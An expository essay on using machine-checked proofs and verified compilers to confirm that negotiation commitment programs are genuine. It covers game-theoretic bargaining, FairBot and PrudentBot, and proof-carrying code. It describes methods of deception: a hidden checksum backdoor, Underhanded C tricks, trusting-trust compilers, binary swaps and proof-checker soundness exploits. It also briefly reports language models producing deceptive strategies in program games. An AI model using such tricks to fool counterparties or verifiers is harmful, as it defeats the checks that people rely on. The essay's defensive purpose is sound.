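# Machine-checked proofs and verified compilers as safeguards against deceptive commitment programs

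## What a counterparty must believe before relying on a commitment program

A commitment program is a computer program that one party to a negotiation appoints to negotiate in its place and shows to the other party, along with a claim about what the program will never do. The owner gives up the freedom to change its mind in the hope of getting better terms. The other party, called the counterparty, must decide whether the claim is true, since the program may contain a way out that the owner hasn't disclosed. The counterparty can demand a machine-checkable mathematical proof about the program. Such a proof often needs a verified compiler, one whose makers have proved that the machine code it produces behaves only as the source code allows. Both tools grew out of research on software reliability, where the usual worry is an honest mistake, whereas a negotiation also involves an opponent who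 profits if the check fails.

### A bargain at 60

A buyer values a good at 100, and supplying it costs the seller 0. The seller shows the buyer a program and claims that it rejects every price below 60 and that it alone will answer offers. The buyer may make one offer. If this is true, any offer below 60 leaves both sides with nothing. If the program is a fake, the seller would accept 30.

Write q for the probability, in the buyer's eyes, that the commitment is real. Only two offers are worth considering. An offer of 60 goes through in either case and leaves the buyer with 100 − 60 = 40. An offer of 30 leaves the buyer with 70 if the program is a fake and with 0 if it is real, so on average with 70(1 − q). (Anything between 30 and 60 overpays a deceiver and still loses an honest seller.) The buyer should therefore offer 60 when

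40 ≥ 70(1 − q), which gives 1 − q ≤ 4/7, or q ≥ 3/7, about 0.43.

So the buyer can justify paying even if the commitment is slightly less likely than not to be genuine. The threshold rises with the price demanded. For a good worth v, a demanded price p and a deceiver's true minimum r, the same steps give q ≥ (p − r)/(v − r). If the seller claims to reject everything below 90, the buyer needs q ≥ 6/7 to justify paying. This result assumes that the buyer can make only one offer. A buyer who could offer 30 and then, if refused, offer 60 without penalty would always try 30 first.

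Honest and deceptive sellers both have a reason to make the claim. A deceptive seller collects 60 instead of 30 if the buyer believes the claim. If the buyer doesn't believe an honest seller, the buyer offers 30, the program rejects the offer, and a trade that would have created 100 of value falls through.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains why a bargainer would want to make a claim that is true and can be proved. In its example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Announcing $16,000 as his limit achieves little, because the seller knows he would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the limit becomes true and the seller must accept it or lose the sale. Schelling observed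 that it is easier to prove something true than something false, and people who ask for proofs about programs hope the same holds there. He added that the seller must be able to see the commitment plainly, and that the seller could find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet cancelled.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes commitment from credibility. An actor makes a commitment by binding itself so that going back is impossible or would leave it worse off, and the commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. A fake commitment succeeds when others believe it even though the actor is not bound. Game theorists have studied programs that read one another's source code since Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists problems with such schemes: the other side may be unable to inspect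 all of the code, or the owner may change it after the inspection.

### An honest program and one with an exception

The seller's claim needs a precise form before anyone can prove it. That form is the specification, the formal statement of what the program must do:

For every history h and every price p < 60, respond(h, p) = REJECT.

The history is everything the two sides have sent each other up to the moment when the program answers. An honest program can ignore it:

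```
respond(history, price):
    if price >= 60: return ACCEPT
    return REJECT
```

A fake needs one more line:

```
respond(history, price):
    if price >= 60: return ACCEPT
    if price >= 30 and checksum(history) == 2718281828: return ACCEPT
    return REJECT
```

The checksum is a 32-bit number computed from the whole record. After the buyer's offer arrives, the seller sends a polite acknowledgement, padded with spaces or stray words until the checksum has the value the seller wants. The buyer cannot test this case beforehand, because the acknowledgement does not exist when the buyer chooses an offer.

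Testing is very unlikely to catch such a line. There are about 4.3 billion possible checksums, so a buyer who tries a million random histories, each with a price between 30 and 60, has roughly one chance in 4,300 of triggering the exception. Anyone reading a four-line program would notice the line, but real programs are longer, and the exception may not look like an exception. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) uses the term "maliciously misleading code" for source code written to look harmless while doing harm.

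The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to write C code that passes a reader's inspection but misbehaves when triggered. The 2015 task came from arms control. Entrants had to write a program that compares a measurement from a supposed warhead with a reference measurement and reports a match for a fake. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which sponsored that round, Linus Åkesson's winning entry was short, readable and innocent-looking, and an adversary could engineer the conditions under which it failed (*“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*).

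Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, reports that about a third of the more than 40 submissions used the same trick. A computation such as 0/0 yields a special value, "not a number", and any comparison with that value counts as false. The same trick could work in a commitment program that computes its minimum price from earlier messages and then runs "if price < minimum, reject; otherwise accept". If the seller can make the minimum come out as 0/0, the comparison is false for every price and the program accepts any offer. Experienced readers are suspicious of an unguarded division, which is partly why Craver left most of these entries off the shortlist. Michael Dunphy's entry included a guard, but it did nothing because the code lacked one "&" and so set the error flag on a copy. Gregory Stewart's entry worked properly until it had made enough comparisons to use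 up a pool of memory, so a test on a fresh copy would have found nothing wrong.

The contest shows that such code can be written, but not how often reviewers miss it. The judges also knew that every entry contained a flaw, whereas a counterparty usually doesn't know whether there is one and has less patience. *ROSA* (2025), which describes a tool for finding backdoors (hidden features that grant undue privileges to whoever knows of them), cites cases in widely used packages such as PHP and xz. It notes that proper auditing takes a human expert such long and painstaking work that often nobody does it.

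Unlike either method, a proof over all inputs requires the seller to account for every path through the code. For the honest program, the proof is short. With any history and any price below 60, the test in the first line fails, so the program goes on to the last line and returns REJECT. This argument doesn't depend on the history, so it holds for infinitely many of them. The same argument fails at the fake's extra line, because the seller would have to show that no history has the checksum 2718281828, and some history does. The buyer doesn't have to find this exception, because the specification is false of the fake and no correct proof of it exists, however well the seller has disguised the line.

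A proof covers only what the specification states, so a seller whose program rejects an offer of 30 still meets the specification if a clerk accepts 30 by telephone. The proof also covers only the inputs the program receives. If the seller's other software passes on an offer of 30 as 60, the program can accept it and still meet the specification.

### Proofs, checkers and the trusted base

The three-sentence argument above is a proof for human readers. A formal proof states the same argument in a fixed language, as a series of steps that each follow from earlier ones by a rule on a fixed list. In practice, a tool often uses the code and the specification to compute the exact formulas the seller has to prove, called verification conditions. A proof checker is a program that tests each step against the rules. The check does not require insight into why the proof works or depend on who wrote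 it. In the project described in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), language models produced the proofs, no human reviewed any of them, and trust rested on the checker and on the statements. A buyer can therefore rely on a proof written by a deceiver, as long as the checker is sound and the buyer knows what statement the proof establishes.

Checking a proof is easier than finding one. Suppose that ten rules apply at every step and the shortest proof has twenty steps. Someone searching blindly faces 10^20 sequences, while someone holding the finished proof has twenty steps to check. Real searches are far from blind, but the gap remains. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) compares this to a puzzle, where confirming a solution takes much less work than solving it, and concludes that when parties distrust each other, the untrusted side should do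 the hard part. In the bargain, that is the seller, who wants the 60.

People write formal proofs with a proof assistant, a software system in which definitions, statements and proofs are all written in one formal language. The most relevant ones here are Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean. A proof assistant is a large program with many search procedures and conveniences, and relying on all of it would be unwise. Most of these systems therefore concentrate the checking in a proof kernel, a small core that rechecks every proof, whichever part of the system produced it. This design rule is called the de Bruijn criterion. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) reports that the proof kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has only several hundred lines, which a determined counterparty could read in a day or two. The same survey found that a majority of the systems it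 covered had no proof kernel.

The trusted base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the notion to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security. The word "trusted" is slightly misleading because, as *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out, it describes code whose correctness is critical, whether or not the code deserves trust.

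The trusted base can exclude both the program that finds a result and the program that checks it. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) reports a large computer search for the smallest sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that sort any input. The argument that the search algorithm is correct is outside the trusted base because the search produces a certificate, data that a separate checker can use to confirm the result. The checker's code is also outside, because its author proved it correct in Isabelle. Isabelle's own proof checking stays inside. A proof kernel can also be verified, as the Candle project has done for HOL Light. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) shows why this is harder for systems with a richer logic, where the kernel's correctness depends on many properties of the type system that somebody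 must prove first.

Small proof kernels also tend to grow. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) describes how Coq's developers added a virtual machine and then a native evaluator because the kernel evaluated expressions slowly. A bug in either could let the kernel accept a false proof. The implementation language can also undo the separation between the kernel and the rest of the program. *Metamath Zero* observes that in a C++ program, undefined behaviour anywhere can compromise the whole run, including the proof kernel, which is why the Metamath Zero system runs its checker as a separate process.

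### The chain a deceiver can attack

A program described as one that "rejects every price below 60" may still accept a lower price, because a deceiver can work in any of six places: the specification, the source code, the compiler, the binary (the machine code file the compiler produces), the running instance and the proof checker. A proof about the source code guards against deception in only one of these places.

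The buyer should check the specification first, because a valid proof of the wrong statement offers no protection. A seller could define "price" in cents, so that the theorem only forbids sales below 60 cents, or more subtly, redefine the "<" sign. *QED at Large* recounts research on this problem, from Pollack's question of how to believe a machine-checked proof to Wiedijk's study of how proof assistants print and read formulas. The formula a person reads on the screen may differ from the one the checker verifies in memory. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. For high-risk cases, among which it counts proof marketplaces and unaligned AI, it recommends that the recipient write the statement personally and use a tool named comparator to confirm that the supplied proof establishes that statement. The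 buyer should do this for the price-60 commitment, where it is easy because the statement fits on one line.

The proof can establish how the source code behaves, but only within its model of the machine. Craver received entries that misbehaved depending on the environment they ran in. Two went wrong if someone changed the number of available processors during the computation, and another if someone changed the recorded owner of a log file. A proof that treats the program as a function of history and price assumes that such changes have no effect. Its author has to justify that assumption or include the environment in the model.

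The counterparty must also trust the compiler. *Trust*, a guide to what Lean users rely on, explains that a proof about a program needs only a correct proof kernel, sound logic and working hardware, but that applying the result to the compiled program also requires trusting Lean's compiler, any hand-written replacement code and the C compiler. An attacker can exploit this dependence. In the "trusting trust" attack, a corrupted compiler inserts malicious code into the programs it compiles, so reading every line of the source does not reveal it. Thompson's version also corrupted the debugger, according to *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, so even inspecting the machine code could have missed the malicious code.

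A less skilled seller can swap the binary instead of tampering with the compiler, supplying a proof about one program and a file built from another. The seller can also show the right binary but run a different one. The buyer therefore needs evidence of what is running on a machine that may be in another country. Remote attestation is meant to provide this through a statement, signed by the hardware, about which program it has loaded. Schelling's leak also applies here, since an owner who can stop the program and start a new one can cancel the commitment on his own.

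Unlike the other components, the proof checker runs on the buyer's side, and the attack arrives inside the proof. The checker could have a soundness bug, which would let it accept a false statement. A Lean proof also comes as source files that can run arbitrary code while the system builds them. *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that building a malicious library without protection can compromise the user's computer, which would make any further check meaningless. Comparator therefore builds the proof in a sandbox and checks the exported result outside it, optionally with a second checker written by other people in another programming language. Even then, according to the manual, the user still relies on the sandbox, comparator, the soundness of Lean's logic and the absence of a fault shared by all the checkers.

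Few projects use the same kind of evidence for every verification step. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes a hardware design in which Lean's proof kernel checked the step from specification to emitted design. Automatic equivalence checkers covered the later steps because no public tool could import general circuit descriptions into Lean. The paper discloses this difference in evidence and treats it as a finding. A counterparty should expect similarly mixed evidence from most sellers and ask which kind covers each step.

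### How far a proof should move the buyer

The following estimate is the author's own, and its inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that a fraction d of sellers deceive. A fraction c of honest sellers can produce a proof that the buyer's checker accepts, and a fraction e of deceivers can get a false one accepted. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a seller with an accepted proof is honest is

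q = (1 − d)c / ((1 − d)c + de).

If d = 0.5 and c = 1, then e = 0.01 gives q = 0.5/0.505, or about 0.99. With the same d and c, e = 1 means that every deceiver gets through, so q = 0.5 and the buyer learns nothing from the proof. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, where the odds of honesty after the proof are the odds before it multiplied by c/e.

| d | c | e | q | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
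| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 30 |

In the first two rows the buyer offers 60 either way, because 0.5 already exceeds 3/7. The proof still helps the buyer, who can offer less to sellers who fail to produce one. With e = 1, the buyer earns 40 from every seller. With e = 0.01, nearly all deceivers have no proof, the buyer offers them 30, and the average gain rises to about 55.

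The last row shows the effect of c. If honest sellers can seldom produce a proof, perhaps because it costs more than the deal is worth, an accepted proof is weaker evidence of honesty, and a missing one is only weak evidence against a seller. With d = 0.5 and e = 0.01, the buyer should offer 60 even to sellers without a proof as long as fewer than about a quarter of honest sellers can supply one. Above that share, the buyer does better to offer 30 to sellers without a proof, and the honest ones among them lose the sale.

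The weakest input is e, which has to cover every place in the chain where a deceiver could succeed. Six places with an independent 1 per cent chance each make it nearly 6 per cent. Assuming independence is optimistic, because deceivers look for the weakest place and tell one another about it. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that allowed a malicious program to get a proof of any statement past the proof kernel. The release note *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that the exploit worked even through comparator. For a deceiver who knew of the bug and faced a buyer using the older version, e was close to 1.

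## Programs that cooperate only when they find a proof

The buyer in the price-60 bargain must decide whether to rely on a program, and could appoint another program to make that decision. Game theorists have worked out what happens when both sides appoint programs that can read each other. They mostly use the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way get 1 each instead of 2.

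### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, let the players submit programs in place of choices. A shared computer runs both programs, and each program can also read the other as a file. One possible program is:

```
if my text == opponent's text: return COOPERATE
return DEFECT
```

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each gets 2. The program defects against a player who submits anything else, so that player gets at most 1. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium, because neither player can gain by submitting a different program. It works even though the players meet only once and cannot retaliate later. Tennenholtz also proved that, in any game, programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure while the others tried to punish them.

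An exact copy can't contain a hidden exception that the counterparty's own program lacks, so this test is hard to cheat. But honest programs fail it too. Critch points out that both programs will defect if one copy has an added comment or is written in another programming language. Two players who both meant to cooperate then get 1 each. If ten versions are equally common, a player meets the same version one time in ten and earns 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 on average, barely more than the 1 that a program that always defects would earn there. A list of approved texts helps a little, but somebody has to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

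Another option is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies this approach, which treats programs that act alike the same way, however they are written. The simplest version never finishes when both programs use it, because each starts running the other, which starts running the first, and so on.

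### Why two FairBots cooperate

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. They call their basic program FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if Peano arithmetic proves "opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        return COOPERATE
    return DEFECT
```

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms about the natural numbers. It can express claims about programs and proofs because one can code their texts as numbers. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because it finds an easy proof that CooperateBot will cooperate. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because the claim that DefectBot will cooperate is false and FairBot finds no proof of it.

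It is harder to see what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will, and neither seems able to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. The two programs do cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved using Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. With □P standing for "Peano arithmetic has a proof of P", the theorem is:

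If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then Peano arithmetic proves P.

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove the formula □P → P, which means "if P is provable, then P is true", only when it can also prove P. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If Peano arithmetic could prove that the hypothesis is true if provable, it could also prove the hypothesis.

Suppose two people each write a FairBot. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

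1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A. Peano arithmetic can prove both, since they only restate the code.
2. Together these give: if □A and □B, then A and B.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each half, so □(A and B) implies □A and □B.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. This is the formula that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in place of P. Peano arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".
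6. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless chain most people expect, in which FairBot 1 must prove that FairBot 2 proves that FairBot 1 proves something. It uses a self-referential sentence S that amounts to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose that S is provable. Peano arithmetic can then also prove that S is provable, and the two together yield a proof of P. Since □P → P, P is true. So if S is provable, then P, which is equivalent to S. This proves S, so S is provable, and P follows.

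The default action matters a great deal. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analyses a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two copies of this program find a proof of mutual defection by the same theorem and defect, even though the program looks friendlier than FairBot. A designer who chose the trusting default to encourage cooperation would get a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

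### Exploitation and PrudentBot

A logic is sound if everything it proves is true. FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so if Peano arithmetic is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. This holds regardless of who wrote the opponent's program or what they intended. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the two conditions that make a pair of FairBots a program equilibrium: they cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to another program. Soundness ensures the second condition, because if a player switches to a program that defects, FairBot defects too and that player gets only 1.

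FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, where it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue that taking the 3 is often the sensible choice. Their deliberately silly example is a person with a cold, who owes the virus nothing for not having mutated into something worse. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

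PrudentBot needs a stronger logic for that test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because Peano arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires knowing that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without the extra axiom, PrudentBot could not cooperate with a copy of itself.

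The table gives the payoff to the program on the left when it meets the program at the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Exact copy | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact copy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A program that always cooperates earns 0 against PrudentBot, even if its owner has proved that it will cooperate. To do better, the owner has to make cooperation depend on what the other program does.

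Barasz and colleagues explain why no program, including PrudentBot, can be the best in every contest. When programs can read one another, someone can write an opponent that punishes any chosen feature of a program's code. Their example, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

### Proofs of limited length

The programs of Barasz and colleagues search through proofs of every length, which no computer can do. Critch limited FairBot to proofs of at most k characters and proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the limit k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose the logic proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, the logic proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For FairBot, f(k) is k.

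How fast f must grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when it is expanded into a proof, within the logic, that the original proof exists. Critch expects the expanded proof's length to grow only in proportion to the original's in a system designed for easy checking. In that case, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of digits in k, so f(k) = k is more than enough.

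The proof stays short because one general argument of fixed length, say N characters, covers every k above the threshold. The proof for a particular limit adds a few lines that insert the number, for a total of about 2N characters, plus a constant and the digits of k. Raising the limit from a million to a trillion characters adds only about 20 binary digits to the proof the program has to find. The theorem doesn't specify the threshold, and Critch and colleagues list calculating actual proof lengths among their open problems. They note that ten characters are too few even to prove that DefectBot defects, while a billion should be ample for that.

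Critch also extended the result to programs that are not copies of each other. Two such programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if both have large enough search limits, including an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. But if an opponent's code is too complicated for FairBot's limited search to prove that it will cooperate, FairBot defects, even when the opponent would have cooperated.

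### Searching for a proof or asking for one

Critch and colleagues define the search as a brute-force check of all strings in alphabetical order, so the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. They also point out that the theorem holds whatever the search order. If the right proof comes first, both programs finish in a fraction of a second.

The opponent can therefore send a proof along with its program, and FairBot can check that proof first. If the proof passes, FairBot has the same guarantee as if it had found the proof itself. If it fails, FairBot searches as before, so an attached proof can save time but never changes the decision. However, a dishonest player can exploit the remaining search by sending DefectBot with a worthless proof, which makes FairBot go through every string up to the limit before defecting.

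The counterparty can avoid this by not searching for a proof and defecting unless the committing party supplies one that passes its check. The counterparty then runs only one check, and the committing party has to find the proof. The committing party is also better placed to find it, since its author knows why the program works. The drawback is that the counterparty defects against honest opponents who can't produce a proof, even when a search might have found one.

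Removing the search also creates a new program, and the theorem about FairBot does not automatically apply to it. Whether two such programs cooperate depends on the proofs they receive, so each proof has to cover both programs and how they exchange proofs. A one-sided commitment is easier to prove. For example, the claim that a seller's program rejects every price below 60 doesn't depend on the buyer's program, so the seller can prove it without Löb's theorem and the buyer only has to check the proof.

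### When a proof must show that a search failed

Some true claims about a program are hard for either side to prove because they depend on a search finding nothing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that proving that a search fails can take a longer proof than the search allows. In its example, a program called AntiBot plays against itself. AntiBot looks for a proof of at most k characters that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found one, it would cooperate, and the logic would have proved something false, which a sound logic cannot do. AntiBot therefore finds no proof and defects, so "AntiBot defects" is true but has no proof of k characters or fewer.

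PrudentBot runs into this problem when its searches have a limit, because its second test may require a proof that the opponent's search failed. Moving to PA+1 no longer solves it, and only a larger limit can help. How much larger depends on how long a proof must be to show that the logic has no contradiction of up to n characters, which is an open question. A party that wants others to be able to verify its commitment is therefore better off basing its cooperation on a successful search than on a failed one.

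Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when FairBot with a length limit meets the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Critch and colleagues had expected FairBot to defect and the other program to cooperate, but couldn't prove it. The two programs are the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are exchanged, but the logic treated the two words differently. Duclaux and colleagues built a logic in which exchanging them turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two searches then succeed or fail together, so the programs choose opposite actions. Since no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot must defect and get 3, while the other program cooperates and gets 0.

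Duclaux and colleagues proved how the programs behave but did not run them, because their proof searches would take too long. They formalised the theory in Lean in about 159,000 lines, most of them written by language models. Lean's proof kernel checked the theorems, but readers still have to trust ten definitions and an existing library of logic.

### Deceiving a program that checks proofs

FairBot's protection disappears if its logic is unsound. An inconsistent logic proves every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, so a FairBot that used one would cooperate with everybody. A logic can also be consistent and still unsound. Suppose someone adds to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. A deceiver can then submit this program:

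```
if Peano arithmetic proves "0 = 1": return COOPERATE
return DEFECT
```

The program always defects, but FairBot can prove in its faulty logic that the program cooperates, so FairBot cooperates and gets 0. Ordinary use might never reveal the fault. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot with the same faulty logic still cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA+1. A deceiver could similarly exploit soundness bugs in real proof checkers.

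A deceiver can also send one program and run another without tampering with the logic, since the proof covers only the text that the counterparty received. Tennenholtz rules out such a swap by assuming that a shared computer both reads and runs the submitted programs. But he adds that the computer need not have the authority to carry out the chosen actions, so a player might still defect after the program returns "cooperate". Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their own setup.

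Suppose a fraction s of opponents show FairBot but run DefectBot, and the rest are honest FairBots. A player who submits FairBot earns 2(1 − s) on average, while one who submits DefectBot earns 1. FairBot is the better choice as long as fewer than half the opponents swap programs. But a swapper who meets an honest FairBot gets 3 instead of 2, so every opponent who can swap has a reason to.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect. Testing can miss such substitutions, as with the fake seller's checksum exception.

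Their simulations cover cases between full disclosure and none. Each program received the probability that it faced each of eight programs, and it cooperated if the total probability of those it would cooperate with was high enough. When programs required a probability of at least 0.5, full cooperation became stable once information reflecting how the programs behave removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent. When they required 0.8, the information had to remove 48 per cent. Programs that required certainty needed full disclosure. A version of FairBot that accepts less than certainty can be exploited even if its logic is sound, because its actual opponent may not be one of the programs its proofs are about.

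Language models can now read an opponent's program without constructing a proof. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well models predict and classify the strategies in such programs, and let them submit their own. Both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged. Unlike a proof in a sound system, a model's prediction does not guarantee that a program will cooperate, so code written to mislead a human reader may mislead the model too.

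## Necula and Lee's packet filters: code delivered with a proof

Operating-system designers faced the buyer's problem in the 1990s. A kernel is the core program of an operating system and has full control of the machine (it is unrelated to a proof kernel). Many kernels let users install packet filters, small programs that examine each packet of data arriving from the network and decide whether to pass it to the user's application. A filter runs fastest inside the kernel, but a hostile filter running there could read other people's data or crash the machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that whoever writes a filter should also prove that it is safe. They called the package of machine code and proof "proof-carrying code".

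### The safety policy

The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy, which serves as the specification for every filter. A filter's author writes or compiles the machine code, works out the formula that the policy requires for that code, proves it, and sends the code and proof in one file. The kernel recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes it. If so, the kernel runs the code without further checks. Because the kernel computes the formula itself, a dishonest author can't substitute one that is easier to prove.

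The policy has three parts. A verification-condition generator turns code into the formula to be proved. A list of axioms and rules defines what a proof may use. A precondition states what the kernel guarantees when it calls the filter, such as which addresses the filter may read. A policy can also include a postcondition, which must hold when the code finishes.

Necula and Lee defined safety with an imaginary processor. It works like the DEC Alpha, the real processor they used, except that it checks every memory access and gets stuck if the policy forbids one. A program is safe if the imaginary processor never gets stuck running it. Once someone has proved a program safe, the real processor can run it without the checks and will behave the same way.

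### From seven instructions to one formula

In Necula and Lee's example, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user. Every entry has two words of memory, a tag and a data word 8 bytes after it. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, but may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel puts the address of the entry in register r0 and starts this program, which adds 1 to the data word if it may:

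```
1      ADDQ r0, 8, r1     r1 = address of the data word
2      LDQ  r0, 8(r0)     r0 = the data word
3      LDQ  r2, -8(r1)    r2 = the tag
4      ADDQ r0, 1, r0     add 1 to the copy in r0
5      BEQ  r2, L1        if the tag is 0, skip to L1
6      STQ  r0, 0(r1)     write the copy back to memory
7  L1: RET                finish
```

The verification condition of a line is a formula that, if true, guarantees that the program is safe from that line onwards. The generator starts at the last line and works back. When a line reads or writes memory, the generator adds the condition that the access is permitted. When a line changes a register, the generator replaces that register in the formula with its new value. In the table, mem[a] means the contents of address a.

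| Line | What must be true before the line runs |
|---|---|
| 7 | nothing |
| 6 | r1 is writable |
| 5 | if r2 ≠ 0, r1 is writable |
| 4 | if r2 ≠ 0, r1 is writable |
| 3 | r1 − 8 is readable; if mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0, r1 is writable |
| 2 | r0 + 8 and r1 − 8 are readable; if mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0, r1 is writable |
| 1 | r0 + 8 and r0 + 8 − 8 are readable; if mem[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0, r0 + 8 is writable |

The author must prove that the precondition implies the formula for line 1. Under the precondition, r0 and r0 + 8 are readable, and r0 + 8 is writable if mem[r0] ≠ 0. The precondition matches the formula once the author proves that r0 + 8 − 8 = r0. Because the processor's arithmetic wraps around to 0 at 2^64, the rule for this step requires r0 to hold a number from 0 to 2^64 − 1, which the precondition also guarantees. Necula and Lee's simple theorem prover found the whole proof automatically.

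### Checking the proof and tampering with it

Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a typed language for stating logics and proofs. In most programming languages, a type specifies whether a value is, for example, a number or text. In LF, "proof of A" can also be a type. One rule takes a value of type "proof of A implies B" and a value of type "proof of A", and returns a value of type "proof of B". If someone supplies a proof of C where the rule requires a proof of A, the types don't match and the checker rejects the file. Checking a proof therefore only requires checking types, and the type checker was about five pages of C code. It took 1.4 milliseconds on the example above.

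The kernel applies the same check to a file that an attacker has altered in transit. Suppose the attacker changes line 6 so that it writes 8 bytes further on, outside the user's entry. The kernel then computes a formula that requires r0 + 16 to be writable. The old proof does not establish this, and the attacker cannot construct a new one because the precondition does not include that permission. If the attacker alters only the proof, the kernel accepts it only if it is still a valid proof of the right formula.

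Some changes pass the check. If the attacker changes the 1 in line 4 to a 2, the program adds 2, but the formula stays the same because it concerns which addresses the program uses, not what it writes there. The original proof is therefore still valid. Necula and Lee call such files tamper-proof in the sense that the kernel either detects a change or can run the changed code without breaking the policy. Similarly, an attacker could raise the minimum in the price-60 program to 70, and the program would still reject every price below 60. A seller who cares whether the minimum is 60 or 70 needs a digital signature as well as a proof.

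### Four filters on a DEC Alpha

The policy allowed a packet filter to read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, but to write only to the scratch area. All jumps had to go forward, which ruled out loops and so guaranteed that the filter would finish. Necula and Lee wrote four filters in assembly language.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | File size (bytes) | One-time check (milliseconds) |
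|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

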